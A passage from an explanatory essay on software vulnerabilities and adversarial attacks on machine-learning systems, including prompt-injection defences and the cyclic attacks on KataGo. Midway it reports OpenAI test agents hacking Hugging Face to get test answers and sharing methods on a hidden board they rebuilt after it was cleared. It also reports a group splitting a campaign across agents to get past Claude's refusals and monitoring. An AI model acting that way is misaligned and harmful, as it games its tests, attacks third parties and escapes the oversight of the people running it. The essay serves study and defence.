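Everything in the collection came from a single group, and the study found no characteristic that reliably distinguished long-lived flaws, perhaps because the sample was too small. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* identifies a more basic limitation. The study measured how often flaws become public, but critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The study would count a flaw as unknown even if two rival agencies had both been using it for years.

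Even so, the small yearly overlap supports one part of Ross Anderson's story about Paddy and Brian. Defenders found and fixed many flaws throughout this period, yet most of BUSBY's collection survived from one year to the next. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, that individual flaws may be very hard to find, or both.

### The honeymoon after a release

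Users report the obvious bugs in new software quickly, the developers fix them, and the reports tail off. If attackers found security flaws the same way, software would be most dangerous on the day of its release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) checked whether security flaws follow this pattern. They matched the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, against more than 30,000 exploitable vulnerabilities made public between 1999 and early 2008.

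A software version counted as having a *honeymoon* if the time from its release to its first publicly reported vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. Of the 700 versions studied, 431 (62%) had one. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first period to the second was 1.54.

That is a modest effect. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant random rate, the first wait would be longer than the second 50% of the time, so that is the fair baseline for the 62%. The share also ranged from 49% for 2004 to 71% for 2002. But if vulnerabilities followed the bug-report pattern, the share would be below 50%, and the data clearly don't fit that.

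In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability reported in a new version had also been present, unreported, in at least one earlier version. In Windows Vista, 61% of the vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows, and many of these dated back to Windows 2000, released seven years earlier.

Clark and colleagues conclude that early on, an attacker's familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code. They found that the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in old code. They also note that Windows XP had 28 vulnerabilities in its first year, while Vista had 66 in its own. Microsoft had pointed out that XP had 119 during Vista's first year, but XP was six years old by then. Its code had presumably not become worse, but many people had learned how it worked.

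Growing popularity could also explain the delay, even if attackers learned nothing more about the code. A new version has few users at first, so attackers have less to gain from it. The paper also mentions that the first discovery may draw other attackers to the same program, or may leave behind tools and ideas that make the next one easier. It didn't test these explanations against each other. Under any of them, a quiet first few months is weak evidence that a program is secure, and reusing old code because it has a clean record can be a mistake.

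### Most flaws never hurt anyone

All of this evidence is biased towards flaws that somebody exploited or thought worth collecting. Nobody writes the history of a flaw that sat in a payroll program until the company replaced the program. When researchers match lists of published vulnerabilities against records of attacks, they generally find signs that only a few percent of the vulnerabilities were exploited. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some attacks go unnoticed, but most known flaws probably never harm anyone.

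Ablon and Bogart doubt whether zero-days matter much to the average organization. Most attacks exploit public flaws that people haven't patched, or trick someone into giving away a password, so the attacker doesn't need a secret flaw. Nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after a fix became available.

Secret flaws matter most to attackers who want to get into one well-defended place. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities in Microsoft software. Ablon and Bogart think any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. So the low rate of exploitation reflects what attackers have needed so far more than how many flaws they could use. It could rise if finding flaws became much cheaper.

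### What AI attackers change

AI models already find software flaws routinely. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and identical instructions, and the agents could talk on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, and agents running Opus 4.8 found 41.

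The cooperating Mythos Preview agents used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 100,000 per vulnerability. Anthropic also tried the simpler method that it uses in Project Glasswing to scan open-source software for flaws, in which each agent works alone on an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, this method found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Overall, the cooperating agents used about a third as many, but around half of their discoveries came from parts of the projects that the solitary agents had not been told to search.

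The two searches had 12 vulnerabilities in common, which allows a rough estimate of how many were there to find. The cooperating agents found about 133 in the shared part of the code, including 12 of the solitary agents' 21. If they found the same proportion of all the flaws there, the total is

133 × 21 ÷ 12 ≈ 233

Together the searches found about 142 of these, which leaves around 90 unfound. The real number unfound is probably higher, because both searches used the same model and so probably missed some of the same flaws. Anthropic also reports that the cooperating agents were still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. All these counts depend on the judgement of the agent that checked the findings.

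The two methods shared 12 findings, which were more than half of what the solitary agents found, although Anthropic considers 12 few enough to call the methods largely complementary. By comparison, outsiders exposed only about 6% of BUSBY's collection in a typical year. The comparison is loose, since BUSBY's rivals were different people looking at many products. Still, if attackers and defenders come to rely on similar models, they may discover each other's flaws far more often than human researchers did. That would help defenders who search first and repair what they find, but hurt anyone who relies on a flaw staying secret, including a company that takes months to distribute a repair.

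AI may also shorten the honeymoon, because a model can read a large program's source code on the day of release, whereas a person needs time to learn it. Anthropic's cooperating agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, two of the ways Clark and colleagues thought one discovery might speed up the next. AI can also find flaws in old code that people had stopped examining, such as the eighteen-year-old flaw in EDK II. Google Cloud expects attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and write exploits faster, and defenders to use it to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

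In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to carry out an espionage campaign. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that the group divided the work among several agents so that each part looked harmless. This got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Judging each request separately usually works for honest users, because their requests don't combine into an attack.

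In 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. The agents shared ways of getting in on a hidden message board they had set up, and at least one decided to carry on because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board at one point without realizing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI's researchers described the intrusion at the Black Hat security conference in August.

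The agents were adversaries, like the bot shopping for shoes, even though no person had wanted to attack Hugging Face. A security team listing possible attackers would probably have thought of thieves, spies and bored students, and would have had no reason to include an agent trying to pass a test.

These tests were unusual because, as Will Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. In late August, outside investigators were still at work, and it was unclear how much alignment training the models had received.

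## What do adversarial examples show about machine learning systems?

The Morris worm got in through the finger program because the code lacked a check, and a programmer could point to where it was missing. A neural network can have flaws that nobody wrote and that can't be traced to a line of code, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Nobody chooses the weights one by one. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a collection of examples.

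Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found flaws of this kind in image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. They started with a picture x that a network classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change r to its pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choice:

minimize the size of r, subject to classifier(x + r) = chosen wrong answer

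"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that small alterations to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. The method worked on every picture tried, for every network studied. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, although the alterations were almost invisible. The paper called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

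Random changes did far less damage than changes chosen to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, chosen changes that typically shifted each pixel by about 6% of the brightness range reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Pictures altered to fool one network often fooled another. In the digit experiments, between 2% and 87% of the altered pictures also fooled the second network, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker who can't get a copy of the target can therefore sometimes use a substitute network to develop the changes.

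### Why a chosen change does more than a random one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that works even for the simplest classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. To raise the total, the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Every change then pushes the same way, and the total rises by

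10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If a coin flip decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the pushes cancel. The typical imbalance among n coin flips is about √n, so the total typically moves by

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The attacker's change moves the total 100 times as far as a typical random change, although it changes no pixel by more than the random change does. With equal-sized weights, this ratio is always the square root of the number of inputs. A random change has about a one in 3.5 million chance of achieving even 5% of the attacker's effect. The attacker doesn't have to search for the right change, because the signs of the weights determine it.

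Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their attack computes the *gradient*, which measures how much the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, whichever increases the error. The attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86% to 90% under attack. Training on digits altered by the attack lowered the rate to 17.9%.

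Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they look convincing only on natural data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged their linear account, reporting that the networks it examined were much less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The square-root arithmetic may still be roughly right, since it only needs many small pushes to add up, but it doesn't fully describe what a deep network does.

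### Rival explanations

Perhaps the attacker is using something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the right label, whether or not people can see it. For a two-way choice with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a pattern f useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

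and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. Some patterns pass the first test and fail the second. A faint texture might predict cats very well, for instance, and yet be easy to reverse with a small change to the pixels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the alterations that fool a network are just glitches in that network. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network would classify it as another class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a restricted version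 of the larger ImageNet collection, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. This suggests that the alterations contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures.

A little of this could have come from ordinary visible patterns that the alterations strengthened. In a harder version of the experiment, every picture of one class got the same wrong label. The new network still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, even though anything visible would have misled it.

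On this account, the network is vulnerable partly because it has learned to classify pictures well. Using fragile patterns would raise its score on an ordinary test, and two networks trained on similar pictures would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why attacks carry over from one to the other. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that use no such patterns, so the account doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of that kind *adversarial bugs* and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

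Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, think they are ordinary errors seen from their worst side. If a classifier makes some mistakes when random noise covers a picture, geometry implies that there are also mistakes very near the clean picture. For a linear classifier the relation is exact:

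distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise added to each number in the input, μ is the error rate on the noisy inputs, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a noisy copy typically lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. A 1% error rate at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions, the noisy copies would typically lie only about 0.17 away, which is closer than the nearest error.

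When Ford and colleagues measured real networks, most of the nearest errors they could find lay about where this formula predicts. A tester can therefore get a warning about small adversarial changes by adding random noise to pictures, without imagining an attacker. But the warning depends on the geometry, and nothing similar connects the honest discount claims in the shop example to the false ones.

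Ford's account concerns how close the errors are, and Ilyas's concerns why the network responds to the changes that produce them, so both can be right. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds a mechanism inside the network. A network usually represents more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures involve few concepts at a time, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate concepts in combinations that no natural picture produces. In small networks built to store concepts this way, the attacks that a search found closely matched those the theory predicted. The share of attacks that carried over between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their concepts more similarly.

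Stevinson and colleagues say that crowding is sufficient but not necessary to produce adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours the same mechanism but concedes that no explanation is widely accepted. Defenders have therefore had to work without agreement on what causes adversarial examples.

### How the defences failed

Defences against adversarial examples have mostly done badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by passing the picture through a step that had no proper gradient or by adding randomness. This made the network's errors harder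 to find but didn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

The defense that held up best was a form of adversarial training. A classifier trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. The new attacks disproved none of the claims made by the defense's inventors, but the defense was only a partial success because the classifier was still wrong more than half the time.

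By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from major conferences and defeated them all. Nearly all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one designed for a different defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, and used only well-known tools. The inventors agreed that the attack worked in every case but one, in which they didn't reply.

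Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people could not automate adaptive attacks because each defence needed its own analysis, but this has become less true. In *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, the strongest group of AI agents defeated 37% of real image defences without human help, and 87% of simplified versions written like homework exercises. Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested, defeated 30% of the real defences, and current models are far more capable.

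### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Some researchers who had helped start this work came to doubt that it had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers put up with the cropping.

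This seems right as a criticism of the threat model. A classifier that keeps 47% accuracy against tiny changes might do much better or much worse against a spammer. Failures are more informative, because an attacker who may change anything can also make small changes. A defence that fails against small changes will therefore also fail under looser rules, as long as the attacker has the same access to the system.

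The comparison between chosen and random changes also remains valid, because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to fool a digit reader. It shows that a system can be nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, hold up fairly well under heavy random noise, and still fail every time against someone who picks the noise. Gilmer and colleagues also agree that moving second is an advantage, because a defender who moves second can collect samples of the attack and train on them.

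### Twelve defences for language models

People have found adversarial inputs for many systems that don't classify pictures, including language models and Go programs that can beat champions. Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. The attacker can write anything they like in that email, so Gilmer's objection barely applies to prompt injection.

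Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences of four types:

- instructions that remind the model what its real task is
- extra training on known attacks
- separate filters that look for suspicious text
- checks that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know

Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack.

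The team had four kinds of attack and chose the ones that seemed most promising for each defence. The first followed gradients, as the image attacks had. The second used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets a score for each attempt and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts so far. The fourth was a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four used feedback from one attempt to choose the next. The team checked the successes by hand because automated attackers sometimes found ways to score well without succeeding.

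The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was clearest for two of the simplest defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. In tests on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an AI agent reads messages and uses tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

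Those headline figures don't hold for every model the defence is used with. The table gives some of the results from AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences, is itself a model with extra training against prompt injection. PIGuard is a filter.

| Added defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
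| None | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | MetaSecAlign | 4% | 99% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a 0% success rate after adding Spotlighting would not have shown whether Spotlighting helped. The adaptive search suggests that it did, since its success rate fell from 75% to 47% when Spotlighting was added. GPT-5 Mini's better results don't settle whether robustness improves with scale.

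The other types of defence did no better overall. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed every time. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks. The results for MELON, one of the defences that rely on a secret, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. With one base model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

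The percentages in the table are shares of attacked cases. The search could make up to 800 tries per case, but its successes usually took far fewer, with medians between 13 and 110. The human contest also reported success rates per attempt, which are very different. When contestants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of their submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. MELON may well have made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but at 0.4% a persistent attacker would still expect to get through after a few hundred tries.

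People and the automated search attacked the same 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat overstates the people's advantage, because many of them attacked each case and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could beat a defence. They didn't estimate whether the attack would be worthwhile. They also left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these defences could not have worked in most of their test cases. So their results don't show that every defence fails. An agent whose actions can't depend on the attacker's text is safe from this kind of attack, but it can't do tasks that require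 reading something before deciding what to do.

### What the attacker learns between attempts

An attacker who tries 800 times might succeed through persistence alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) helps separate persistence from learning. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked and defended in 21 made-up tasks, such as guarding a password or judging a research paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers. The defender started each round with no memory of the others.

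Across 945 contests, the results depended heavily on how many rounds counted:

| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract on the website of ICML, a major machine learning conference, gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the rounds ended, so an attacker who continued for more rounds would probably have done better.

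The rise alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

That is close to Gemini's figure. It could also fit the other two, because by the rule of three, zero successes in 315 first rounds is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%. A separate experiment on three of the tasks gives better evidence. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see that history won none.

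Memory helped defenders too. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that kept no memory of the conversation and 17 of 54 against one that did. An attacker can often get around a defender's memory by opening a new session for each attempt, so Jain and colleagues used the defender without memory as their standard case.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up, Opus 4.6 gave away a password in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a change to a paper's review scores, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. A company that chose a model by its average could therefore pick the one most vulnerable at the task the company needs. The tasks involved no real tools. Most combinations of model and task in the main experiment had only five contests, so the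 overall ranking is less reliable than the results of the two follow-ups.

A defence can also stop some attacks without affecting others. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the original task description over later additions that contradicted it. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 contests. Attacks using forged review scores fell from 13 successes in 45 contests to none, but the password still leaked 18 times in 45 contests, the same as before.

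## Why can game-playing programs that beat champions lose to weak opponents?

Programs that play games like Go usually learn by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Every training game therefore includes an opponent that is trying to win, whereas an image classifier trains on pictures that nobody chose to fool it. One might expect self-play to expose a program to most ways of losing before it plays an outside opponent.

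### Breaking even against a copy

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win scores 1 point and a loss costs 1. Against its own copy the player breaks even, since neither of two identical players can have an edge. But an opponent that always plays paper beats the rocks, ties with the papers and loses to the scissors, and so gains on average

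0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1 points a round

No other opponent gains more, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player that chose each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero.

The opponent that always plays paper is a terrible player, because someone who always plays scissors beats it every round. The original player beats the scissors player by 0.1 points a round. Each of the three beats one of the others and loses to the third, so no ranking from best to worst can predict the winner of every match.

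Self-play would reveal this gap, because the copy sometimes plays paper, which scores better than the alternatives, so training would shift the player towards it. Scissors then becomes the better choice, and then rock, so a simple learner may keep cycling through the three. Idealized forms of self-play provably settle on a strategy with zero exploitability, and in small games real training can come close. *EMAgnet* (2026) measured exploitability exactly in a version of rock-paper-scissors and two small card games, and all the training methods it compared reduced exploitability to a low level.

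In games that small, training can try every option many times, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions. When two copies of a Go program train against each other, they mostly make moves that both rate highly, so they seldom reach positions that other moves would lead to. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes earlier work by Trudeau and Bowling, which found that starting every game from the opening position can leave a program poorly trained on important later positions. When a rare position does come up, both copies tend to misjudge it in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake.

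### How KataGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each side's chance of winning. A search then tries out the promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. During self-play, KataGo trains its network to predict the moves the search chose, which improves later searches. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, its creator says he named the program after kata, the sequences of movements that martial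 artists practise without an opponent.

### An attacker that plays badly and wins

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that had stopped learning. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

The adversary's training resembled KataGo's, with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so the team first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it improved.

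The adversary first learned to exploit the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. It claimed one corner and left stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and KataGo passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, the scattered stones stopped it from counting the territory around them. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo.

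The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different adversary, using about 14% as much compute as training KataGo took. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. At that setting, the team estimates, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary, using 600 visits per move, still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

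The adversary wins by first placing a small group that looks dead, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, giving up most of the rest of the board. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

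Nobody is certain why loops cause so much trouble. Wu suggested that information spreads through the network as if travelling round the loop, and that the network doesn't detect when it has returned to the start. It would then count the same liberties several times and treat the loop as very safe. In the Go Magic interview he adds that some rules of thumb about which groups survive work for ordinary shapes but fail for loops. The loop itself does seem to be responsible, because when Wang and colleagues broke the loop in some positions by changing the colour of a stone or two, many versions of KataGo changed their evaluations dramatically, even though the real state of the game was barely affected.

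More search helped KataGo but did not fully protect it. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten positions where it had played a losing move with 1,600. The adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it used ten million visits, compared with 6.4 when it searched less. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million.

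A stronger network wasn't always harder to exploit. As the adversary improved against later versions of KataGo, it began losing more often to an early, weaker one. The team's Go expert thinks that the early version, like a beginner, made so many unnecessary defensive moves that it often saved the ring by accident, without being any better at detecting the trap.

### Who else can use the trick

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and after more than 2,300 online games against the public it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. It was at a disadvantage against people because it still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Even so, its poor results suggest that it had found a flaw in KataGo rather than an easier way to become a strong player.

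Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it must often have been wrong about what these programs would play.

People adapted better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on one Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used what the team calls cyclic attacks against several leading programs.

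Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these flaws. Some people knew that Go programs could misjudge loops, but not that an opponent could reliably bring one about. This is odd because every opponent in Go wants to win. But they had tried to win by playing good Go, which rarely leads to a loop. To exploit the flaws, someone had to look for moves that work against KataGo even though they are bad in general.

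### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version using a moderate amount of search. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring of stones, but the ring now formed at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

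In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after KataGo had trained on more than twice as many of these examples. They also tested two defences of their own.

For the first defence of their own, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. After its turn, KataGo with at least 16 visits typically beat all the adversaries it had met so far.

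The other tested a possible explanation. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and so might learn to judge a group from local patterns that fail on a large ring. Tseng's team built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

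None of the three defences held against newly trained attackers. The win rates depend heavily on how much the defended program searches:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic examples, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic examples, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic examples, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
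| Cyclic examples, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from the researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*. The two attackers had different training, so the higher figure for the May 2024 version doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker.

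In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a line of play that relies on taking one back. But the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids, but in ordinary games the rule very rarely changes which move is best.

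All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and what stood inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, and anyone who understood the first version could defend against the rest, but KataGo apparently had to learn them more or less one at a time. The transformer failed too, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may lead a program to explore less.

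The defences did make the program harder to attack. The separate attacker in the table used less than 5% of the defended program's compute to reach an 81% win rate at 512 visits, but it stopped improving at higher visits. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The defender struggled because each round provided only one new attack to learn from, so many possible variations never came up.

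Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Tseng's team mention another group's network, which combines convolution with a transformer and misjudges fewer rings, but still gets some wrong. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, thanks to examples added by hand, but he calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties, the shape of the spaces inside them and how they interact with nearby groups, so there are too many combinations for anyone to supply examples of them all.

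### Poker, robots and StarCraft

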